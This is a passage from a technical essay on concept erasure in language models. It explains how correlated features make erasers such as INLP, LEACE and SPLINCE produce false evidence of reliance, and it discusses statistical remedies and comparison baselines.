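Kumar and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three collections of real text. In the first, a classifier judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept is whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "no" or "never". The other two collections consist of tweets. In one, a classifier judges whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept is the author's gender. In the other, a classifier judges whether a tweet is positive, and the concept is the author's race. The researchers trained each classifier,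 built on the language model RoBERTa, only on texts with a single value of the concept, for example tweets by women. Because gender never varied in these tweets, using it could not improve the predictions.

They then froze the classifiers and ran INLP, the eraser that repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction. They ran it on samples whose task and concept labels agreed in a chosen share of cases, κ. At κ = 0.5 the two labels are unrelated. If each label's two values are equally common, κ = 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.6, as in the running example.

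Erasing only the concept should not have changed these classifiers' accuracy. But accuracy on the contradiction task fell to chance at every κ above 0.5, and accuracy on the two tweet tasks fell below 60 percent. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifiers relied on negation, gender and race.

Kumar and colleagues used a fourth dataset to check directly what a classifier was using. Each sentence consisted of ten random words, and the classifier had to predict whether they were number words. The concept was length, which the researchers varied by adding the word "pad" ten times. With κ = 0.8, accuracy began to fall at the seventh round of INLP. By then, changing the padding shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percent, more than it had before the erasure. INLP was supposed to remove the concept but had made the classifier depend on it more,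 so stopping early would not have helped.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. First, training only on tweets by women removes the incentive to use gender, but it doesn't force the classifier's weight on gender to zero, because a feature that never varies can serve as part of the constant term. Second, only the artificial sentences allowed a direct check.

INLP is also an unusually destructive eraser. Suppose that a task feature w and a concept z each take the values 1 and −1, with a correlation of 0.6. LEACE turns w into w − 0.6z, which always has the same sign as w. A frozen classifier that predicts from the sign keeps all its accuracy, although the mean squared change in its scores is 0.36. If the features were continuous, some predictions near the boundary would flip. A precise eraser would therefore have produced a smaller false positive than the ones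 Kumar and colleagues found, and sometimes one that doesn't change accuracy.

### Why a probe picks up other features

A probe for z will use w if w helps it predict z. Kumar and colleagues proved that the probe may use w even when z's own features allow perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximize the *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. With enough training, probes trained with the usual logistic loss also approach the maximum-margin solution, provided that some linear probe can separate the classes.

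The result requires the examples nearest the boundary to follow the correlation, so that w separates them too. For example, suppose that most determiners have the hidden state (1, 1) and most other words (−1, −1). The exceptions are long determiners, at (2, −1), and short words of other classes, at (−2, 1). A probe that uses only the first number classifies every word correctly, with a margin of 1. But training will produce a probe that gives the second number half as much weight as the first, because this raises the margin to 1.34. The boundary is then farther from the typical words and closer to the exceptions, so that all four groups are equally far from it.

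INLP then deletes the direction (2, 1). A readout that used only w now receives 0.8w − 0.4z, so it also depends on z. This is how INLP can make a classifier use length. Further rounds can't restore the original w, and each one shrinks the state until nothing is left.

LEACE doesn't train a probe, so this proof doesn't apply to it. It changes w for the simpler reason that w and z correlate.

Kumar and colleagues recommend testing an eraser on a classifier that doesn't use the concept, and rejecting the eraser if the classifier uses the concept afterward. For amnesic probing, the same classifier can also show how large a change to expect when a classifier doesn't use the concept. In the running example, a readout that uses only w would show a change of 0.36, so a researcher should not take a change of that size in another readout as evidence that it uses the concept.

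They also propose a score for how much a classifier depends on a concept. It uses only the examples that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without a negation:

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier}}\right|.$$

If the classifier gets 60 percent of these examples right and a clean one gets 90 percent, the score is 0.33. A score near zero means the classifier classifies the exceptions about as well as one that had no reason to use the concept.

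### Balance the text

The most direct remedy is to choose text in which z and w are unrelated. In the running example, an eraser fitted to such text removes the determiner mark and leaves shortness alone. The output then changes by β_z², the quantity the researcher wants. Data from Kumar and colleagues support this approach. On the contradiction task, INLP reduced the classifier to guessing at every setting except κ = 0.5.

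The researcher has to fit the eraser to the balanced text. If they fit it to ordinary text and use balanced text only to measure the change, the eraser still subtracts 0.6z from w, and the false effect is still 0.36.

Balancing reduces the effective sample size. Suppose that class and length are both yes-or-no properties, each split evenly, with a correlation of 0.6. Then 40 percent of words are short determiners, 40 percent are long words of other classes, and long determiners and short words of other classes make up 10 percent each. Keeping equal numbers of all four combinations leaves 40 percent of the data. Keeping every word but giving the rarer combinations more weight yields about the precision of a balanced sample 64 percent as large as the original. In general, the relative size for weighting is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, equal sampling keeps only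 10 percent of the words, while weighting yields about the precision of a balanced sample 19 percent as large as the original.

The exceptional words may be unusual in other ways. Long determiners such as "whichever" are rare, as are many short nouns such as "ox". A sample with many of these words can remove the correlation between class and length but create one between class and some third property. The researcher should compare the balanced groups on frequency and any other property she can measure.

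The researcher should balance a property of the input, such as the number of letters, rather than the network's own estimate of length, which may be a mediator.

### Remove only what the correlated concept can't predict

A researcher can also keep the ordinary text and erase less. Regressing z on w splits z into a part that w predicts, 0.6w, and a remainder,

$$z_\perp = z - \rho w,$$

which is uncorrelated with w and has variance 1 − ρ², or 0.64 here. She then runs oracle LEACE with z⊥ as the label. Regressing the two numbers in the hidden state on z⊥ gives slopes of 1 and 0, so the edited state is

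$$h' = (0.6w,\; w).$$

The edit replaces the word's class with the class predicted from its length and leaves w unchanged. The output changes by β_z z⊥, so the mean squared change is 0.64β_z². If the readout gives z no weight, the output does not change.

The table applies this to the four readouts from the earlier comparison of full erasure with deletion of the z coordinate.

| What the readout uses | β_z | β_w | Full erasure | Eraser fitted to balanced text | Partial removal |
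|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z alone | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| w alone | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, same direction | 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Both, opposite directions | 0.6 | −1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Partial removal avoids the false positive in the second row and detects the reliance that full erasure misses in the fourth row. Dividing its results by 0.64 gives β_z² in every row.

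I derived this method from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem; it makes w a control variable.

With a frozen linear readout, erasure gives the researcher the same information as regressing the model's outputs on z and w together. The researcher learns more from erasure when later layers are nonlinear, because it involves running the model on the altered state.

After partial removal, a linear probe can still explain 36 percent of the variance of z, but a linear readout cannot be using what remains. It gives the same weight to both parts of z, so if that weight were above zero, removing z⊥ would have revealed it. A nonlinear readout could still be using what remains, because it might respond to that part and not to z⊥.

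The method works poorly when the correlation is high. At ρ = 0.9, z⊥ has only 19 percent of the variance of z, so even strong reliance on z produces a small change in behavior. And if w is a mediator, partial removal measures only the direct effect of z.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) take a related approach to training classifiers in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. They estimate directions for the task and the unwanted concept together, and remove only the concept's directions.

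### Preserving the covariance with the task

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLINCE, an eraser that, unlike partial removal, is meant to stop linear probes from recovering z. The paper's motivating case is a program that screens job applications. Erasing gender from the program's hidden states may also erase information about profession, because many professions are mostly male or mostly female.

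SPLINCE multiplies the hidden state by a matrix P that satisfies two conditions:

$$P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{ht} = \Sigma_{ht}.$$

The left-hand condition makes linear probes for z fail, as in LEACE. The right-hand condition leaves the covariance between the hidden state and a task label t unchanged. SPLINCE uses the matrix that meets both conditions while changing the hidden states least.

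This sounds like a cure for false positives, but it isn't one when the readout is frozen. In the running example, let the task label be w. The edited state is then

$$h' = \frac{w - 0.6z}{0.64}\,(0.6,\; 1).$$

After SPLINCE, a readout that uses only w receives 1.5625(w − 0.6z). The covariance of this output with w is still 1, but the output has changed by a mean square of 0.5625, compared with 0.36 for LEACE. The remainder w − 0.6z has a covariance of only 0.64 with w, so SPLINCE scales it up to restore the covariance to 1. Scaling can't bring back the 0.6z that the edit removed, so it moves the output further from its original value. In general, the false effect is ρ²/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between w and z. At ρ = 0.9, it is 4.26, more than four times the variance of the original output.

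Something similar may have happened when Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on frozen Llama models. They used sentences about professions, each with one score for how male the stereotype is and another for how male the word's meaning is ("waiter" scores high and "waitress" low). They erased the stereotype score at the last layer and measured how each score affected the odds of the model continuing with "he" rather than "she". The table gives the factor by which one unit of each score multiplied those odds.

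| Model and eraser | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| with SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| with LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| with SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| with SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| with LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| with SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

They want a model that goes by facts rather than stereotypes, so 24.27 is a good result for them. In a test of reliance it is a side effect, because the model now responds to the factual score much more strongly than before. Llama 3's response is weaker than before, though the other erasers weaken it more. The behavior therefore changed in both models even though the covariance was preserved.

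The stereotype factors are all below 1, so the edited models slightly favor "she" for stereotypically male professions when the factual score is held fixed. The same reversal occurs in the running example, where LEACE leaves the output w − 0.6z, which decreases as z increases if w is held fixed. A positive correlation between the stereotype and factual scores would explain the reversal in Llama.

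SPLINCE is more clearly useful when someone retrains the readout. Holstege and colleagues prove that without a penalty on large weights, all erasers that remove the same directions give the same predictions after retraining. With such a penalty, SPLINCE beat LEACE and SAL at classifying biographies and toxic comments when the concept and the task were strongly correlated in the training data. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help and that the method sometimes fails at middle layers.

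### Pairing parts of different hidden states

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) break the correlation inside the network instead of in the text. They want to measure how well a set of directions captures a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural.

Their example is a model that produces only two verb forms, "goes" 70 percent of the time and "walk" 30 percent. One coordinate of the hidden state encodes number, and the other encodes the verb. Deleting the number coordinate is the correct erasure, but the verb coordinate still carries the full 0.88 bits of information about number, because "go" is always singular here and "walk" is always plural. Removing everything that predicts number would require deleting the verb coordinate as well.

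To avoid this, Guerner and colleagues split each hidden state into a concept part and a remainder. They combine the concept part from one context with the remainder from another, chosen independently, and have the model predict a word. Across these combinations, the remainder is informative about the predicted word's grammatical number only if the model uses the remainder to choose the word. In the running example, the researcher would combine the z of one word with the w of another.

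Guerner and colleagues applied the measure to the directions that LEACE finds in GPT-2 and Llama 2. The *erasure* ratio is the share of the information about the concept that is absent from the remainder, and it averaged 0.64 across concepts and models. The *encapsulation* ratio is the share that the concept part carries by itself, and it averaged 0.50. A perfect split would score 1 on both. Two other ratios check that the concept part holds little else and that the remainder keeps the other information about the next word. For English verbs, erasure was close to 0.8 in both models. Replacing the concept part also let the researchers control whether the models produced singular or plural verbs, but the same method failed for grammatical gender in French.

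Independent pairing helps only if the split is right. In the running example, LEACE splits the state into a concept part, (z, 0.6z), and a remainder, (0, w − 0.6z). A readout that uses only w still receives 0.6z from the concept part, no matter how a researcher pairs the parts, so the measure shows an influence that z doesn't have. Guerner and colleagues say they can't tell whether their imperfect scores come from correlations of this kind or from concepts the models store nonlinearly.

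Also, no text would produce the combined states. Guerner and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that the correct directions would maximize, not a description of ordinary text. But a network's response to an impossible state may be weak evidence of how it handles real ones. The hypothesis behind MANCE, that edits do less damage when they stay close to natural states, is a reason to treat such results with care.

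### Inaccurate measures of the correlated concept

Balancing and partial removal both assume that the researcher can measure w. Counting letters is easy, but measuring properties such as sentiment, topic or formality requires annotators or another model, and both make mistakes. Even an exact letter count may be the wrong measure if the network represents length in syllables or tokens.

Suppose that the measure is w plus random error, with reliability λ, and that the true coefficient on z is zero. Holding the measure fixed then gives z a false coefficient of

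$$\beta_w\,\frac{\rho\,(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda\rho^2}.$$

The table gives its value when β_w = 1 and ρ = 0.6, along with the mean squared change in output after partial removal with oracle LEACE.

| Reliability of the measure of w | False coefficient on z | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| No control variable | 0.60 | 0.36 |

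A reliability of 0.8 is respectable in psychology, but it still leaves 28 percent of the original bias. The regression estimates the effect of w from words that are alike in z. Among those words, w has a variance of only 0.64, while the error still has a variance of 0.25, which is 28 percent of the total of 0.89. The same measure leaves more of the bias when the correlation is stronger, reaching 57 percent at ρ = 0.9.

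Balancing on the inaccurate measure has the same weakness. If the variables are jointly normal and the researcher weights the text so that z is unrelated to a measure of w with reliability 0.8, the true w still rises by 0.17 for each unit of z.

### More data makes the error more convincing

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how often inaccurate control variables lead to false findings. In its example, more people die in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, because both happen in hot weather. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 days on which pool deaths and ice cream sales had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. But when they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation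 was still 0.33 and statistically significant. In 10,000 repetitions, the correlation remained significant 92 percent of the time after controlling for the ratings.

They also calculated how often a regression would wrongly find an effect for other sample sizes and correlations. In each case the control variable fully explained the relationship, so a test at the 5 percent level should have found an effect only 5 percent of the time.

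| Sample size | Correlation of the control with the predictor and the outcome | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate rises down the table even though the correlations get weaker. A larger sample reduces the standard error but not the bias, so the false coefficient ends up many standard errors from zero. Erasure experiments are especially prone to this because large samples of text are easy to collect. In the running example with a reliability of 0.8, the false coefficient of 0.17 is about 3 standard errors from zero with 100 independent words, and more than 70 with 47,095, the size of the test set that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used.

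Westfall and Yarkoni found that moderate reliability, roughly between 0.3 and 0.7, produces the most false positives. They assume that the predictor and the control are equally unreliable, so when reliability is very low, nothing reaches significance. But if a researcher's labels for z are accurate, the false coefficient keeps growing as the measure of w gets worse.

They recommend structural equation models, which treat each measure as a true value plus error and estimate the relationships between the true values. This requires some knowledge of the reliability, λ. If two annotators measure w independently and make equally large random errors, the correlation between their measures estimates λ. The researcher can also calculate what reliability would reduce the coefficient on z to zero, which is 0.8 in the example. If the annotators' measures gave an estimate of 0.95, random error in w could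 not explain the whole coefficient.

### An inaccurate measure works better as an outcome

Researchers often defend an estimate by showing that it barely changes when they add a control variable. In *Poorly Measured Confounders Are More Useful on the Left*, Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2018) argue that this may not be reassuring, because adding a sufficiently inaccurate control variable never changes the estimate much. They suggest making the variable the outcome, on the left-hand side of the regression, and checking whether the supposed cause predicts it. Economists call this a *balancing test*.

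In the running example, suppose the measure of w has a reliability of only 0.1. Adding it as a control variable lowers the coefficient on z from 0.60 to 0.56, so a researcher might conclude that length doesn't matter. But if she regresses the same measure on z, the slope is 0.6, the same as it would be without error, because random error in an outcome makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it.

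The two tests also differ in how much they have to estimate. By the omitted variable formula, the movement in the coefficient is the product of two slopes, that of w on z and that of the output on w. The balancing test needs only the first. In large samples, the test statistics satisfy

$$\frac{1}{t_{\text{movement}}^2} = \frac{1}{t_{w\text{ on }z}^2} + \frac{1}{t_{y\text{ on }w}^2}.$$

The slope that is fewer standard errors from zero limits the test. If the slope of w on z is 10 standard errors from zero and the slope of the output on w is 2 standard errors from zero, the movement is slightly less than 2 standard errors from zero.

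Pei and colleagues calculated detection rates for samples of 100. When error made up 85 percent of the control variable's remaining variance, the comparison of coefficients detected the confounder at most 65 percent of the time, even at the strongest imbalance they considered. The balancing test detected that imbalance almost every time. The comparison can be the better test when several confounders are measured accurately and all are related to the cause, because it combines them into one number. If only one is related to the cause, the balancing test is better even without measurement error.

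Pei and colleagues also warn against trusting the new estimate when adding a control variable changes the result. A fall from 0.60 to 0.17 shows that the first estimate was wrong, but the second is right only if w is the only confounder and is measured accurately.

### Checking whether the erasure moved w

The corresponding test for erasure, derived here from their argument, is whether erasing z changes a probe's reading of w. The researcher trains a linear probe for w on the original hidden states, freezes it, applies it before and after the erasure, and regresses the change in its reading on z. In the running example, full erasure lowers the reading by 0.6 for each unit of z. Random errors in the labels for w matter little, because with enough data a least-squares probe trained on w plus error learns the same weights as one trained on w.

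Like the earlier probe for length, this probe must be trained on text in which z and w are unrelated. Kumar and colleagues' result applies to it as much as to a probe for z.

She should also check the probe's numerical reading, not only its accuracy. When z and w take the values 1 and −1, LEACE changes the reading by a mean square of 0.36 without changing its sign, so accuracy stays at 100 percent. In the MANCE paper, Avitan and colleagues compare erasers in 119 settings using a similar check, which they call *surgicality*. They train probes for other concepts on the edited states and treat lost accuracy as damage. But a newly trained probe can adapt to the edit, while a frozen readout can't, so their check may miss changes that matter for amnesic probing.

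Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes a check before any erasure. The researcher collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in the concept, finds the directions in which their hidden states differ, and tests whether movement along these directions goes with changes in length, sentiment or topic. The researcher may conclude that the network has no clean direction for the concept, and should then not claim to have isolated it.

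After full erasure on ordinary text, a probe's reading for w will move whenever w and z correlate, whichever eraser is used. The test then shows which properties moved and by how much. It is more useful after balancing or partial removal, which should leave w unchanged. If the researcher used a measure with a reliability of 0.8 for partial removal, the probe's reading will still move by 0.17 for each unit of z that the measure did not predict. She can detect this movement even if she believed her measure was accurate.

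A change in the probe's output doesn't prove that the change in behavior was a false positive, because the readout may not use w. To check whether it does, the researcher can remove the part of w that z doesn't predict. This doesn't affect the readout that uses only z, so the full effect of 1.00 after erasing z was genuine. It changes the output of the readout that uses only w by 0.64, while removing the part of z that w doesn't predict has no effect on that readout.

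## Compare with other edits

A readout is trained on the hidden states that the network normally produces, so almost any large change to those states can reduce its accuracy. A drop in accuracy after an erasure is weak evidence that the model uses the concept until the researcher knows how far accuracy drops after a comparable edit that doesn't target the concept.

### Random deletion and returned labels

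Elazar and colleagues ran two checks on each erasure. First, they took the erasure as evidence that the model relied on the concept only if it did more damage than deleting the same number of random directions. Second, they restored the erased label by attaching 32 extra numbers to each edited state, using the same 32 for every word with that label, and retraining the readout. If accuracy recovered, they concluded that losing the label was enough to explain the damage.

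Their result for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, shows that random deletion is an uninformative comparison when an erasure is large. Their eraser, INLP, removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell from 94.12 percent to 7.05 percent. Deleting 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.31 percent, a drop 94 percent as large.

The comparison also could not have shown much of a difference. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, INLP made 820 deletions, more than the state has dimensions. Accuracy was 4.67 percent after both the erasure and the random deletion, presumably because nothing was left in the state and BERT gave the same answer every time. In the main version, random deletion alone brought accuracy most of the way down to that level. The later LEACE experiment better supports Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations are important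 for word prediction, because it removed only 41 directions, and deleting 41 random ones did almost no harm.

Elazar and colleagues also erased the distinction between one part of speech and all the others, with the word hidden. They used 60 rounds of INLP each time, so the resulting drops in accuracy are easier to compare with one another than the drops for whole concepts. Accuracy was 56.98 percent before erasure, and random deletion lowered it by less than a point. Erasing the distinction between determiners and other words lowered it by 5.94 points, compared with 1.19 for nouns and 1.03 for adjectives.

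After INLP, giving a retrained readout the erased labels brought accuracy back to 97.26 percent for coarse part of speech but only to 73.78 percent for grammatical relations. Accuracy before the edit was 94.12 percent, but a retrained readout that gets the labels with unedited states scores 3 to 4 points higher, so it is a fairer baseline. Grammatical relations fell about 24 points short of that baseline, so INLP must have removed information that these labels cannot replace.

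Full recovery is less informative. In the running example, when the readout uses only w, LEACE leaves it with w − 0.6z. If the researcher returns the label z and retrains the readout, the new readout can add 0.6z and recover w exactly. Performance then returns to its original level, even though the original readout gave z no weight. Returning z can therefore reveal excess damage, but it can't show that the model relied on z instead of w.

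### Stronger comparisons

Deleting random directions is a weak comparison even for a small erasure. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino et al., 2023) found that deleting a few random directions consistently had no effect on the accuracy of the language models it studied. Hidden states vary far more along some directions than others. A random direction usually carries little of that variation, while the directions that encode a concept a probe can easily read may carry much more.

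We can add 98 numbers to the hidden state in the running example, each with a variance of 0.01 and unrelated to z and w. Erasing z with LEACE then moves the states by a mean square of 1.36, of which 1 comes from z and 0.36 from w. Deleting one random direction moves them by 0.03 on average. For the readout that uses only w, erasing z changes the output by a mean square of 0.36. This is about 700 times as much as random deletion, so the erasure easily passes the comparison even though the model gives z no weight.

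Several other comparisons are possible. These are proposals based on the running example, not procedures from a published erasure study.

A researcher can match the size of the edit by computing how the erasure moves each word's state and then applying one random rotation to all of these movements. Each state then moves exactly as far as it did under the erasure, but in a direction unrelated to the concept.

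The researcher can also shuffle the labels among the words and fit LEACE again. Shuffled labels have almost no covariance with the hidden states, but LEACE still fully deletes whatever direction chance produces. Because LEACE first rescales the state so that all directions have equal variance, the deletion doesn't favor directions with little variance. With a frozen linear readout and two classes, it changes 1/d of the output's variance on average, where d is the number of dimensions. Shuffling needs more care with other erasers. Oracle LEACE's edit shrinks toward zero as the data grow, and INLP stops immediately, because its probe can't predict shuffled labels, unless the researcher fixes the number of rounds.

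A third option is to erase a different concept that a probe can predict equally well, such as the topic of the text, with the same number of classes and similar class sizes. This shows how much it harms the network to lose something it does represent. But if the network uses topic, the comparison will overstate the general damage, so it is better to try several concepts.

The table gives the change in output for the readout that uses only w. The first three figures are averages over many random draws.

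| Comparison erasure | What it matches | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a random direction | Number of directions | 0.0005 |
| Rotate the edit at random | Distance each state moves | 0.014 |
| LEACE with shuffled labels | Eraser and class sizes | 0.01 |
| LEACE on an unrelated concept | Probe accuracy | 0 |
| LEACE on a concept with a correlation of 0.6 with w | Probe accuracy and relation to w | 0.36 |
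| *LEACE on z itself* | | *0.36* |

Only the concept that correlates with w reveals the false positive, because the other comparisons measure general damage and the damage here is specific to w. Call this concept v, and suppose it is related to z only through w. If the readout uses only w, erasing v has the same effect as erasing z. If the readout uses only z, erasing z changes the output by 1.00 and erasing v changes it by 0.13. The researcher needs some idea of what w is to find such a concept, but she doesn't need every word labeled for w.

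One natural comparison is to erase an arbitrary grouping of words, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Hewitt and Liang found that probes often predict such labels well because hidden states contain so much information about the word itself. Elazar and colleagues mention this work but argue that the method is unsuitable for amnesic probing. A model needs information about which word it is processing, so erasing even a meaningless grouping can do real harm. That harm may still be a useful benchmark, since part of speech is also a grouping of words. If erasing part of speech does no more damage than erasing random groupings of the same size, the result is not evidence that grammar matters.

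### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks produces spurious findings, and they propose comparing a trained network with copies that have random weights. In one experiment, they trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the hidden states of BERT and of 20 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained network did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of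 speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. Random networks can do well on such tests because different words still produce different hidden states, and a probe can learn which states belong to which words.

Méloux and colleagues tested probes, but their idea extends to erasure. A random network can't predict words, so erasure can't lower its accuracy. The researcher can instead measure the share of the output's variance that the erasure changes, fitting a new eraser to each random copy. If the share is as large in the random copies as in the trained network, the change probably reflects differences between the input words rather than anything the network learned. A larger share in the trained network shows that training made a difference, but the network may have learned to use w. Méloux and colleagues call ruling out artifacts that also appear in random networks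 "a very low bar".

They also give a formula for turning repeated comparisons into a p-value. If B random networks give B comparison results, and n of these are at least as large as the result for the trained network, then

$$p = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1}.$$

The same formula works for shuffled labels or rotated edits. With one comparison, the p-value can't be lower than 0.5. With 20, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result is significant at the usual 5 percent level only if it is more extreme than all 20. A researcher who tests all twelve of BERT's layers and divides the 5 percent equally among them needs at least 239 comparisons per layer.

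### States that no input produces

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if the edited states are unlike anything the network normally computes. Suppose the network stores a word's class as z = 1 for determiners and z = −1 for all other words, and a nonlinear readout computes z². The output is 1 for every word, so it doesn't depend on class. Erasure sets z to 0, a value that no word has, and the output falls to 0. The mean squared change is 1, the same as for a readout that outputs z itself and does depend on class.

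Regression has a similar problem called *extrapolation*, which means predicting the outcome for cases unlike any in the data. If every school district has classes of 15 to 25 pupils, a straight line fitted to their test scores will still give a prediction for classes of 60. That prediction assumes the trend stays straight beyond 25 pupils, which the data can't test. Similarly, a constant, z² and the absolute value of z all fit the real words perfectly and differ only at values of z that no word has.

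The parallel is inexact because a regression may give the wrong answer for a class of 60, whereas a network's output for an edited state is a real output of that network. The mistake is to treat that output as evidence of how the network handles ordinary text.

This is the problem that MANCE, the eraser from July 2026, tries to avoid. Avitan and colleagues assume that natural hidden states lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. MANCE erases a concept in small steps:

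1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, and find the direction in which each state would have to move to change the probe's prediction most.
2. Find the state's nearest neighbors among unedited states, and the main directions in which these neighbors differ.
3. Keep only the part of the movement that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbors differ a lot.
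4. Move the state by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbors, and repeat.

The method makes 60 such passes over the data and trains a new probe every eight passes. A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the classes differ most in spread.

Avitan and colleagues tested these methods in 119 settings. Thirty-nine paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts, which were gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 80 used 40 attributes of faces in photographs, each with two sets of other attributes to preserve. The team trained a new nonlinear probe for the erased concept and measured what remained by how many percentage points more accurate the probe was than always guessing the most common class. They measured damage by how much accuracy probes for other concepts lost.

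In the language settings, with at most one point of damage allowed, LEACE alone left an average of 19.1 points of the concept. Applying MANCE afterward reduced this to 1.5. With up to three points of damage allowed, MANCE++ left an average of 0.0 points in the 37 of 39 settings where it stayed within the limit. Erasure was harder on the photographs when the attributes to preserve correlated strongly with the one to erase. In that case, MANCE++ stayed within one point of damage for only 19 of the 40 attributes, while Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear eraser, did so for 2.

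To test whether staying near natural states was responsible, Avitan and colleagues ran a version of MANCE++ without that constraint. With a limit of three points of damage, it left 9.8 points of the concept and stayed within the limit in only 30 settings. This is good evidence for the method as a whole. But the unconstrained version also used one step size for every state, while MANCE++ adapts the step to each state's neighborhood. The effects of direction and step size therefore can't be separated in this experiment.

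All of these results come from probes. The experiments didn't feed the edited states back into the models to test whether the models' behavior changed. Amnesic probing also has a conflict between keeping states natural and sparing correlated concepts. If nearly all determiners are short, an edit that makes a state less like a determiner's while keeping it natural will tend to make it more like a longer word's too. In the extreme case where w always equals z, any edit that changes z and keeps the state natural must change w by the same amount. An edit that changes only z would produce a state that never occurs naturally in the network. More text with long determiners would ease the conflict by making that combination natural.

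A researcher can at least measure how unnatural her edited states are. She can use the distance that MANCE uses to check whether edited states are farther from their nearest unedited neighbors than unedited states are from theirs. If they are much farther, a comparison erasure should move its states just as far from unedited ones as the original erasure did.

### Replacing the concept

Another way to avoid unnatural states is to give the concept a different value instead of removing it. The readout that computes z² still outputs 1 when we replace z = 1 with z = −1, which correctly shows that the output doesn't depend on class.

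Canby and colleagues compared removal and replacement in BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The concept they removed or replaced was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The concept to preserve was whether the noun just before the blank ("keys") is singular or plural, which shouldn't affect the verb.

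They measured the effect of each edit with separate probes, which they trained on unedited states and then froze. To keep the probe for one noun from relying on the other noun, they trained both probes on sentences in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated.

*Completeness* measures how close the probe's prediction for the subject comes to the target. The target is a probability of 1 for the new value after a replacement, and 0.5 each for singular and plural after a removal. The score is 1 if the prediction matches the target and 0 if it is as far away as possible. For example, if the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.835 after a removal, the prediction is 0.335 from the target out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 0.33.

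*Selectivity* measures how little the prediction for the other noun changes. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 before the edit and 0.7 afterward, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.78. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

The table gives the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

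| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient methods | Replacement | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |

INLP deletes the directions its probes find, while AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes the state along those directions until it crosses the probes' boundaries. The gradient methods change the state in whatever way most quickly changes a nonlinear probe's prediction. They were the most reliable in BERT's first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three.

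Canby and colleagues attribute the gap between INLP and AlterRep to the fact that every sentence's subject has a grammatical number. One can turn "boy" into "boys", but no English noun corresponds to a subject with its number removed. The probes were therefore never trained on states like the ones INLP produces, and may give confident but unjustified outputs on them. Words such as "sheep" are close to an exception, but a model that reads "the sheep" may represent the number as uncertain, which is different from not representing it.

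If their explanation is right, INLP's low completeness may reflect only a frozen probe's unpredictable outputs on unfamiliar states, so it doesn't measure how much information about number remains. The frozen readout could be unpredictable on those states too, which is a stronger reason to prefer replacement than the scores are. The selectivity scores of 0.78 and 0.72 are also limited because they cover only one other concept.

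Replacing a concept allows a more specific prediction than erasing it. If a model chooses between two verb forms entirely by the subject's number, erasing the number should reduce the model to guessing, while replacing it with the opposite should make the model choose the wrong form every time. BERT chose the right form 98.62 percent of the time before the edit, and AlterRep lowered this almost to zero at most settings. General damage to the model is unlikely to produce such a consistent reversal.

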